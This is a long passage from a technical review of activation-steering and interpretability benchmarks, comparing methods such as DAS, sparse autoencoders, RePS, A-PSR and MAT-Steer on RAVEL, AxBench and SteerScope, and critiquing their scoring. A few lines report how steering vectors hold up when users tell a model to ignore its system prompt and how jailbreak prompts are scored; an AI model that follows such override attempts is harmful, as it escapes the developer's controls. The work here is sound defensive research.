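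The remaining methods train on the swap. One learns a mask that selects individual coordinates of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by gradient descent, with a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the source's value after the swap. These losses measure only Cause, so Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions whose loss also rises when the swap changes an answer about another attribute.

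They tested on entities absent from training and, separately, on familiar entities with new prompt templates. These are the 2024 Disentangle scores for Llama 2 7B, averaged over the five entity types:

| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
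| Mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Only the learned subspaces clearly beat the 50% score for doing nothing. Principal components did best on most attributes when they swapped the largest number of dimensions, which would explain why their score is so close to that of swapping the whole activation. A probe can detect an attribute reliably and still may not provide a reliable way to change it. A linear classifier at layer 7 identified the continent of an unfamiliar city 96% of the time, but swapping the probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer about the continent in only 21% of cases.

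The averages also combine very different failures. On new cities, three of the results were:

| Method and target attribute | Cause (%) | Iso (%) | Disentangle (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder, language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 |
| DAS, country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Multi-task DAS, country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |

The sparse autoencoder hardly changed the language. DAS changed the country reliably but also altered most of the other answers. Multi-task training lowered Cause by 18 points and raised Iso by 53, which is worthwhile here but not in every case. On the past tense of unfamiliar verbs, multi-task DAS reached an Iso of 88.4% but a Cause of only 1.2%, so it had learned to change almost nothing. Plain DAS changed the past tense 92% of the time but kept the other attributes only 12% of the time, presumably because it swapped the whole verb. A verb's past tense, singular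 form and pronunciation may be too closely tied to its identity for any subspace to separate them.

Researchers choose how much weight to give each goal during training. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a later study of causal methods, uses multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. It describes sampling pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the other attributes. A different ratio could change the balance of Cause and Iso, even with the same method and model.

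Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with every supervised method. Intervening on a subspace for country also changed the language, and intervening on one for latitude also changed the longitude, even with multi-task training. Language and continent were easier to separate. Separation also depended on the layer. For the country subspace, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Trying to separate two attributes in an early layer may fail even if the model separates them in a later one.

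### The same facts in newer models

Huang and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders in this comparison on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, and any error in reconstructing the activation counted against the method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed both problems in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used large, publicly available autoencoders, added the reconstruction error back after each swap, and selected entries with a mask trained on the outcome of the swap instead of with a classifier.

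The tests use Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and cover the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, and the score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. A method that changes nothing gets the second half right, and some of the first half by chance, because the two cities in a swap may share a continent or a language.

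Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured this floor by swapping random subspaces. The table gives the score at each method's best layer, with their random subspaces in the first row and their own method, PSI, in the last:

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
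| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Principal components, with mask | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| PSI | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |

DAS again does best on every attribute. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder entries are no better units for a swap than the raw coordinates of the activation. The result for Llama's language attribute strengthens this conclusion, because the autoencoder scores exactly the same as the floor, a random subspace. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark.

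Even the DAS scores are less impressive than they look. If DAS left every other answer intact, a score of 67% on Gemma's country attribute would mean that it changed the country correctly in only 34% of the relevant questions. If it disturbed some of the other answers, its success rate on country would be higher. The combined score doesn't show which of these happened, so Huang and colleagues' separate Cause and Iso scores are more informative.

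The source prompt also affects scores. For Gemma's country attribute, they were generally lower when the source was a free-form Wikipedia sentence about the other city than when it was a question about one of that city's attributes. A swap that works between two structured prompts may therefore work less well with ordinary text.

PSI is designed to work without the labelled answers that DAS needs. Muratore and Mathis list the possible answers and train a subspace so that swapping it transfers the model's own probabilities over that list. PSI matched DAS on a multiple-choice task given the same amount of data and training, but trailed it on all three city attributes in both models, probably because the model's probabilities are unreliable here. On continent prompts, the model ranked the correct value first among the listed names only 43.8% of the time.

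*From Directions to Regions* (2026) drops the assumption that an attribute occupies a few straight directions. It groups activations into regions and describes each activation by its region and its position within it. Using only the centres of the regions, the method scored 86% on continent, 64% on language and 59% on country. These results are from validation data, so they don't show that the method beats DAS, but they suggest that much of the information about a city's continent lies in which region its activation belongs to. Adding a fixed vector works badly with such regions unless the same shift moves activations from every source region into the target region.

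*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition on the benchmark, reports significant gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear methods for rewriting activations. Only one team entered this part of the competition, and the gains cover several tasks, not just facts about cities. Muratore and Mathis keep their method linear because a flexible enough nonlinear map might construct the attribute instead of finding it, which makes its success weaker evidence about the model.

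Newer autoencoders have not clearly closed the gap. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training constraint to stop an autoencoder from splitting one concept among several entries, and reports about the same RAVEL score with and without it.

### From a successful swap to steering

RAVEL's great strength is that the target value and the model's original answers are both known, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is formal enough or still on topic. Its questions also cover the attributes most likely to change by accident, unlike those of a general knowledge test such as MMLU.

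But RAVEL counts any change to another attribute as a side effect, even one that follows from the intended change. A city's country determines its continent, so if an edit moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe, the model's answers can't all be true. Huang and colleagues score this as a complete success, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the model stores the two facts separately. A developer who wants the model to write about a Japanese Paris would count the unchanged continent as an error.

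The scores also cover only a short answer immediately after the question. They don't measure whether the model would keep describing Paris as a Japanese city for a whole paragraph, or whether that paragraph would make sense. They don't cover setting several attributes to chosen values at once, because every attribute except the target is supposed to stay the same.

A subspace that works well for swapping doesn't guarantee that a single steering vector exists. On this task, Mueller and colleagues let DAS use an eighth of the activation's dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B that is 512 directions, or 2,097,152 trained numbers, compared with 4,096 for one vector. DAS also requires searching for the right place to swap. Muratore and Mathis needed between 52 and 96 training runs for each combination of model and attribute to cover every layer and candidate token. *HyperDAS* (2025) proposes replacing this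 kind of search with a hypernetwork, a second network that learns where to intervene.

Setting an attribute to a requested value is harder than copying the value from another prompt. In a swap, Tokyo's activation supplies the pattern for "Japan", but a developer who steers usually has no source prompt and must produce the pattern another way. Muratore and Mathis tested one way to do this on multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B, where the attribute was the position of the chosen option. They trained a small linear controller that takes the requested answer and the model's current probabilities, and computes a change to the activation within a given subspace. The controller produced the requested answer 81.7% of the time in a subspace trained for swapping with DAS and 83.9% of the time in a subspace of principal components of the same size, so training the subspace for swapping gave no advantage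 for control.

Training the subspace and controller together raised this to 94.8%. Compared with training the subspace for swaps alone, joint training lowered swap accuracy by 1.9 points and raised control success by 7.9 points. Muratore and Mathis did not run the controller on city attributes, so they did not test whether a subspace that scores well on RAVEL can also be used to change a city's country to a requested one.

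## Tests with one target concept in generated text

RAVEL can score an answer as right or wrong because every city has one country. Free text has no single correct answer, so AxBench (Wu and colleagues) uses a judge model to decide whether a response contains a chosen concept and still answers the request. Each concept is an attribute with two values, present and absent, and the target value is always "present". Later work has reused AxBench's concepts and its score, so weaknesses in either affect several sets of results.

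### How AxBench builds its data

1. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 short concept descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for sparse autoencoder entries. Language models wrote these labels. One in the full collection is "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues".
2. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each concept belonged to text, code or mathematics. It then answered 72 instructions of that kind and worked the concept into every answer.
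3. Gemma 2, the model under test, answered 72 other instructions in its usual way. About 70% of these were text instructions, whatever the concept.
4. Each method learned from these 144 examples, which cost less than one US cent per concept to generate.
5. The steered model answered 10 new instructions per concept, in at most 128 tokens each. They came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chat models.
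6. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers.

Steps 2 and 3 produce two groups that differ in more than the target concept. For a code concept, all the positive examples answer coding instructions, while most of the negative ones answer ordinary questions. The difference between the groups' means would therefore point partly from prose toward code, whichever code concept was the target.

The judge gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating is for how well the answer includes the concept, the instruction rating for how closely it relates to the request, and the fluency rating for how natural the language is. The score is their harmonic mean:

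score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is 0, so a helpful and fluent answer that omits the concept scores 0, as does incoherent text about the concept. The formula treats the three ratings alike, so a score of 1.5 can mean that the concept is faint, that the answer strays from the question, or that the language is clumsy.

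### Prompting first, fine-tuning next

The table gives the mean scores for Gemma 2, with the steered layer in the column headings. Prompting does not depend on the layer, but its scores can differ between columns because each column has its own list of concepts.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
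| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
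| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Gradient-trained vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting leads because of its results on the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT did as well as prompting. Moving to the 9B model raised prompting's score by more than 0.3 points and LoReFT's by about 0.05. Among the methods that add a fixed vector, only ReFT-r1 scored close to fine-tuning.

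Sparse autoencoders scored below the difference of means at every layer. Setting the chosen entry to a fixed level instead of adding its direction lowered the average score further, from 0.165 to 0.088. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are part of the problem. If a label says "apple trees" but the entry responds to something else, steering with that entry will miss the target concept. The other methods learn from examples written to fit the label, so a wrong label doesn't hurt them. The low scores reflect both the autoencoder's directions and the quality of their labels, though anyone who picks an entry by its label faces the same problem.

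Raising the steering strength lowered the instruction rating for every method. The concept rating mostly kept rising in the later layers, but rose and then fell in the earlier ones. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of the steering methods at any given instruction rating.

### Training a vector on preferences

Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap to prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected the training loss. Chat models learn partly from preferences between answers, whereas a gradient-trained vector learns only to make target answers likely. Their method, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, with the concept in y₊ and not in y₋. Training compares the two answers once with the vector v added to the activations and once with its direction removed:

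d₊ = (β₊/n₊) log P(y₊ with v added) − (1/n₋) log P(y₋ with v added)

d₋ = (β₋/n₋) log P(y₋ with v removed) − (1/n₊) log P(y₊ with v removed)

loss = −log sigmoid(d₊) − log sigmoid(d₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. Removing v means subtracting an activation's component along v whenever that component is positive. The weight β₊ is the larger of 1 and log P₀(y₋) − log P₀(y₊), where P₀ is the probability under the unsteered model. The weight β₋ is the same with the answers swapped.

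An earlier method, BiPO, also trained in both directions, but like direct preference optimization, it measured each probability relative to the unsteered model, which kept the steered model close to the original. RePS drops this constraint because the original model may almost never write the desired answer, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. If y₊ begins 40 log units less likely than y₋, then β₊ is 40 and, for answers of equal length, the first term of d₊ has 40 times the weight of the second, so this half of the loss works much like ordinary gradient training on y₊.

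The next table also uses AxBench's score. "Likelihood" means the ordinary loss. The vector, LoRA and LoReFT rows differ in what is trained with this loss.

| Method and loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
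| Vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS improved the vector's score in every column, by 0.04 to 0.10 on Gemma 2 and by 0.01 to 0.04 on Gemma 3. LoRA trained with RePS beat the prompt on the 2B model, but the prompt scored higher on every larger model. On the two Gemma 3 models, the prompt led the best vector by 0.26 and 0.28. The Gemma 3 tests used a different set of 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens, so model size alone doesn't explain the jump between the 9B and 12B columns.

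In AxBench, the gradient-trained vector scored 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. The likelihood-trained vector in the RePS experiments, which uses essentially the same loss, scored 0.788, a bigger change than the preference loss produced. Differences in training may explain this, since the RePS experiments drew a random steering strength for each training step and tried 72 combinations of settings for each method and loss on Gemma 2. A very low score in the first AxBench table may therefore reflect poor training settings rather than a limit of fixed-vector steering.

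The trained RePS vector can also suppress a concept. On Gemma 3 12B, a prompt did this better under normal conditions, scoring 1.297 against the vector's 1.035. (For suppression, the judge's concept rating counts in reverse.) When users told the model to ignore its system prompt, the vector did better, scoring 0.870 on 20 concepts with checkable rules, against 0.427 for the system prompt in its better placement. Users can't switch off the vector with a message, because the developer adds it to the activations.

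### Eleven side effects in SteerScope

AxBench measures only two side effects, a loss of relevance and a loss of fluency. Yang and colleagues measure eleven in SteerScope, their evaluation suite. They compare 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B: 19 that change activations, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Of the 15 metrics, one measures how strongly the concept appears, one measures transfer to other languages, and two measure dependence on the training data. The other eleven cover side effects:

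| Possible side effect | Test | Metrics | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less relevant or fluent answers | AxBench's judge ratings | 2 | 500 |
| Loss of knowledge | MMLU | 1 | 500 |
| More false beliefs | TruthfulQA | 1 | 500 |
| Social bias | BBQ, with contexts that do or don't settle the answer | 2 | 500 |
| Weaker language understanding | SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks | 1 | 50 |
| Weaker mathematics | The easiest level of MATH | 1 | 50 |
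| Ignored format instructions | IFEval | 1 | 50 |
| Harmful answers, or refusals of harmless requests | JailbreakBench | 2 | 50 |

The training data also differ from AxBench's. For each of 500 concepts, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 contrastive pairs, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction. The answers therefore don't differ in instruction or in which model wrote them. This doesn't seem to have greatly changed how well the difference-of-means method works. At layer 20, the method raised AxBench's score by 0.22 on the 2B model and 0.35 on the 9B model, close to the scores of 0.18 and 0.32 in AxBench. The comparison is rough because the concepts and the choice of strength differ.

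To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues measure how much each metric worsens relative to the unsteered model and divide by the metric's range, which is 2 for a judge rating and 1 for the others. A drop in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 counts as 0.2, and a drop in MMLU accuracy from 56% to 50% counts as 0.06. The composite is the unweighted average of these values over all eleven metrics, with improvements counted as negative.

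Stronger steering generally increased both the concept rating and the composite. The most effective activation method was A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers at every layer. At the strength with the best AxBench score, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. Whenever an activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompt did, its composite was also larger. Methods trained by gradient descent generally had better trade-offs than those computed from activation statistics.

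A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does, but it also does more damage. Someone who needs very strong expression of a concept might accept that damage.

The equal weights are a choice, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some other method, at any strength, produced a stronger concept and smaller side effects than the main prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of draws on either model. When the draws put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, it happened in 11% on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. Another method may therefore be better than the prompt for a developer who cares about only one or two side effects, but probably not for one who cares about all eleven.

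At low steering strengths, some methods raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy as a side effect. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, which suggests that the gain came from the concept rather than from an arbitrary small change to the activations.

### Why A-PSR can beat the prompt in AxBench and not in SteerScope

Yang and colleagues also compare A-PSR, LoRA and prompting on AxBench's own measure, the judge's ratings, using 50 text concepts with 20 English instructions each. All figures are changes from the unsteered model. The simple prompt is a fixed sentence requiring content related to the concept, even if it makes no sense.

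| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in AxBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | Main prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 9B | Main prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B | Simple prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
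| 9B | RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

A-PSR has the highest AxBench score on both models, even though its answers are less relevant and less fluent than those of the main prompt. This is possible because the score is a harmonic mean. An answer without the concept scores 0, while an otherwise perfect answer whose relevance rating drops from 2 to 1 loses only a quarter of its score. Suppose one method fully expresses the concept in half of its answers and keeps every relevance and fluency rating at 2. Half of its answers score 2 and half score 0, for an average of 1. A second method fully expresses the concept in three quarters of its answers but lowers every relevance rating to 1. Its average is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is higher even though all its answers are less relevant to the question.

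Most of A-PSR's damage also lies outside the three ratings. On the 9B model, its composite of 0.12 implies total losses of about 1.32 across the eleven metrics. The relevance and fluency losses in the table, divided by their range of 2, contribute only 0.10 and 0.05 of this total. The other nine metrics therefore account for about 1.17, or 0.13 each on average. The same calculation for the 2B model gives 0.10 each. These are estimates, because the table covers only text concepts while the composite also covers code and mathematics. They suggest that AxBench's score misses nearly nine tenths of the measured damage on the larger model.

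The prompt's advantage may come partly from the kind of test. Five of the eleven metrics use only the probabilities of given answer options. A model that has read "mention apple trees" can still pick the right option, but a steering vector changes the activations even when the answer can't mention them. A developer who needs the concept only in open-ended conversation, rather than throughout a mixed workload, could avoid some of the resulting loss in performance by switching the vector off for exam questions.

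LoRA has no comparable advantage over the prompt. On the 2B model, it expresses the concept slightly more strongly, but its text is less relevant. On the 9B model, it does worse than the prompt on every rating in the table. Prompting results depend heavily on wording. On the 9B model, the simple prompt expresses the concept more strongly than A-PSR does, but it loses so much relevance that its AxBench score falls below the main prompt's.

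### Fewer examples and other languages

Yang and colleagues tested how much data each method needs by training it on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and comparing the gains in AxBench's score with the gain from all 144. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and the difference of means achieved a relatively large share of their full gain with only a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. HyperSteer had an advantage because its auxiliary network trains jointly on many concepts.

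A large share of a weak effect is still weak. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, averaged over five different selections of examples, the gains were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main prompt (no examples) | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| RePS | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

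A-PSR learned slowly relative to its own best result but still beat every other trained method. It also had more information to learn from, because it imitates the effect of the main prompt's instruction. Its gain depended somewhat on which examples it received. On the 2B model, the standard deviation of the gain for a single concept across selections averaged 0.12. For each method, Yang and colleagues kept the strength that worked best with all 144 examples. A vector trained on six examples might need a different strength, so both tests may understate what some methods can do with little data.

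For the language test, the methods learned from English examples and then steered answers to the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average gain in these four languages divided by the gain in English:

| Method | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main prompt | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
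| ReFT-r1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| RePS | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

A vector learned from English examples can still introduce its concept in other languages, but it usually reduces the answer's relevance and fluency more than it does in English. On the 2B model, HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages, but its relevance loss grew from 0.34 to 0.72. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency.

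Retention can mislead when the starting effect is small. The linear probe had the highest retention on the 9B model, 1.23, because its gain rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The judge's instructions also don't mention language, so a steered model that answered a Korean question in fluent English might not be rated lower, even though a Korean reader might find the answer useless.

### Broad and narrow targets

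*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, which tests steering toward targets that range from broad attributes to exact wording. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts at each of three levels of specificity. For redundancy, the broad target is more redundancy, the middle target is an immediate paraphrase, and the narrow target is the characters "(i.e.,". A judge rates answers from 0 to 4, again with a harmonic mean. On Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains, the difference of means scored 3.00 at the broad level and 0.09 at the narrow level, while RePS fell from 3.02 to 1.92. A plain prompt scored 2.96 at the broad level and 3.12 at the narrow level. RePS also matched the plain prompt at the broad level on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, although a prompt with three examples beat it on both. Prompting's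 advantage thus depends heavily on the kind of target, and it may be small for broad attributes.

### Weak points in the design

This matters for AxBench and SteerScope because both take their concepts from sparse autoencoder labels, which Wu and colleagues warn tend toward single words. If narrow targets are the hardest for a steering vector, both benchmarks understate how well steering would work for tone or personality. Xu and colleagues used different models, examples and judge instructions, so their results support this explanation but don't prove it.

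The labels also produce odd tasks, such as answering a request for advice while including a concept about file errors. GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek had to write the training answers for these tasks, and the instructions allowed some incoherence as long as the concept appeared. Methods that learn from these answers may produce less relevant text partly because the examples were less relevant. A request for a formal answer about the sky doesn't create this conflict, since an explanation can be both formal and accurate.

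Judge error is a second source of doubt. In AxBench's check, five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge's ratings therefore match people's about as well as people's match each other's, but a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variation. Averaging over thousands of answers largely cancels random errors, but not a consistent bias such as extra credit for any mention of the concept's keywords. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive examples and rated the steered answers, so methods that copied its style might have benefited if it rates its own prose more highly. SteerScope reduces this risk by having DeepSeek write the examples. SteerScope's control vector, built from randomly assigned labels, changed the score by only −0.01 on the 2B model and 0.03 on the 9B model, which shows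 that the judge rarely detects a concept that is absent.

The choice of strength can favour or handicap a method. For its language and data tests, SteerScope chooses one strength per method on the same instructions it uses for evaluation, which can inflate scores, though probably not by much. With 5,000 answers at each of 14 strengths, picking the highest average would add at most about 0.02 to a score if the answers were independent, while A-PSR's leads over the prompt in the English test were 0.10 and 0.15. AxBench prevents this inflation by using separate halves for selection and evaluation, but with only five answers per strength, its choice for each concept is very noisy. Steering methods will therefore often run at a worse strength than they could, a disadvantage compared with prompts, which have no strength setting.

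There is little evidence on full fine-tuning. Both benchmarks tested it on only 20 concepts, and AxBench tested it only on the 2B model. If concept scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 20 concepts has a standard error of 0.11. This error is larger than the gap between full fine-tuning and either LoReFT or LoRA in AxBench's averages, so these results are not enough to rank the three methods. SteerScope's language test has full fine-tuning results for only 13 concepts on one model and 15 on the other.

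SteerScope also applies every single-layer method at layer 20, because HyperSteer, FLAS and the single-layer version of PSR had used it. That layer is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B model. In AxBench, the difference of means did much better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20, so using layer 20 probably lowered some methods' scores on that model. The choice did not affect A-PSR, which steers at every layer.

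Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the largest model in any of these tests has 27 billion parameters. In AxBench, larger models followed prompts much better, but most steering methods improved less or not at all. If that pattern continues, prompting would have a larger lead on current models, though the RePS vector's lead over prompts under attack might also grow. When users told Gemma 3 to ignore the system prompt, the prompt's score fell from 0.427 at 12 billion parameters to 0.275 at 27 billion, while the vector's fell from 0.870 to 0.734.

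## Tests with several attributes steered at once

A developer may want an answer that is both formal and short, or formal without being cautious. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others. In the tests below, several attributes have target values at once.

### Two attributes with overlapping directions

Suppose a model computes a formality score u₁·h and a brevity score u₂·h from an activation h, where u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors with cosine similarity 0.6. An answer has an attribute when its score is above zero. Both scores start at −1.

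Adding au₁ raises the formality reading by a and the brevity reading by 0.6a. The answer becomes formal at a = 1 and, unintentionally, short at a = 1.67. A developer who wants a long formal answer could try adding a(u₁ − u₂) instead, to raise formality and hold down brevity. Each unit of a then raises formality by only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the answer becomes formal at a = 2.5, when brevity has fallen to −2. Subtracting only the overlap makes the answer formal with a smaller change, and it leaves brevity the same because u₁ − 0.6u₂ is perpendicular to u₂.

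| Vector added | a at which formality reaches zero | Brevity at that point | Length of the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| au₁ | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| a(u₁ − 0.6u₂) | 1.56 | −1 | 1.25 |
| a(u₁ − u₂) | 2.5 | −2 | 2.24 |
| a(u₁ + u₂) | 0.625 | 0 | 1.12 |

If the developer wants both attributes, as in the last row, the overlap shortens the shift needed. A cosine of −0.6 lengthens it to 2.24. In general, the shortest shift that raises both readings by 1 has length √(2/(1 + c)), where c is the cosine between the two directions. With linear readings, overlap affects how far the activation has to move, but one vector can still reach every combination of values unless the two directions are parallel.

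Steering more attributes at once limits how strongly each can be steered, even when they don't overlap. The sum of K perpendicular pushes of length 1 has length √K. If the text becomes incoherent when the combined push exceeds some length, each of three equally steered attributes can have only 1/√3, or 58%, of the push it could have alone.

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots summed steering vectors for several behaviours into one and called the result "largely unsuccessful". Most later methods start from that finding.

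### A gate for each attribute: MAT-Steer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, argue that adding every vector to every token causes conflicts and pushes some tokens too far. Their method, MAT-Steer, gives each attribute t its own vector θ_t and its own gate:

h' = h + Σ_t sigmoid(w_t·h + b_t) θ_t

It then rescales h' to the original length of h. The gate resembles the one in PSR, but the sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. MAT-Steer applies this formula in one layer, to the tokens of the question. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

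- the distance between the steered activations of bad examples and the activations of good ones, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, which also responds to differences in spread and shape that a comparison of means would miss
- the squared gates on good examples, which need no steering
- the size of the gates on bad examples, so that few vectors act on any one token
- the squared cosine between each pair of steering vectors

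The last term pushes the vectors toward being perpendicular, but adding one attribute's vector can still change the other attribute. In the example above, θ₁ could be u₁ and θ₂ the part of u₂ perpendicular to u₁. The two steering vectors would then be perpendicular, but adding θ₁ would still raise brevity by 0.6 per unit. The loss has no term that pushes θ₁ toward being perpendicular to u₂.

Nguyen and colleagues trained one set of vectors for three attributes and tested it on three multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, Toxigen for toxicity and BBQ for social bias. The baselines included examples in the prompt, LoRA with two kinds of training, merged LoRA updates, and four steering methods. These are some of the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

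| Method | Truthfulness (%) | Toxicity (%) | Bias (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| LoRA, preference training | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LITO, the best other steering method on average | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer scores best on truthfulness, harmlessness and lack of bias, which shows that steering for less bias didn't severely reduce truthfulness. But each question tests only one attribute, so the scores don't measure how often a single answer has all three.

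The second test does score several attributes of the same answer. HelpSteer is a dataset of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o rated new answers on the same five scales, and MAT-Steer won a comparison if its answer had the higher average. It won 56% of its comparisons with LITO, 60% with supervised LoRA and 74% with merged LoRA updates.

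An average can hide losses on some attributes behind gains on others. Here it also favors longer answers, because Nguyen and colleagues count high complexity and high verbosity as desirable. An answer rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 1 for complexity and verbosity averages 2.8, so it scores below an answer rated 3 on all five, even though the second answer is less helpful, correct and coherent. Nguyen and colleagues also report that MAT-Steer's margin over supervised LoRA grew by 5.65 points as the number of attributes rose from one to four, but the margin would also grow if both methods got worse and LoRA did so faster.

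One supporting comparison is meant to show that choosing the right tokens matters more than steering fewer of them. Its results supposedly all come from Llama 3.1 8B, but the scores without steering are identical to those given elsewhere for Qwen2.5 7B, while the MAT-Steer scores are the ones for Llama.

### A step along a classifier's gradient: K-Steering

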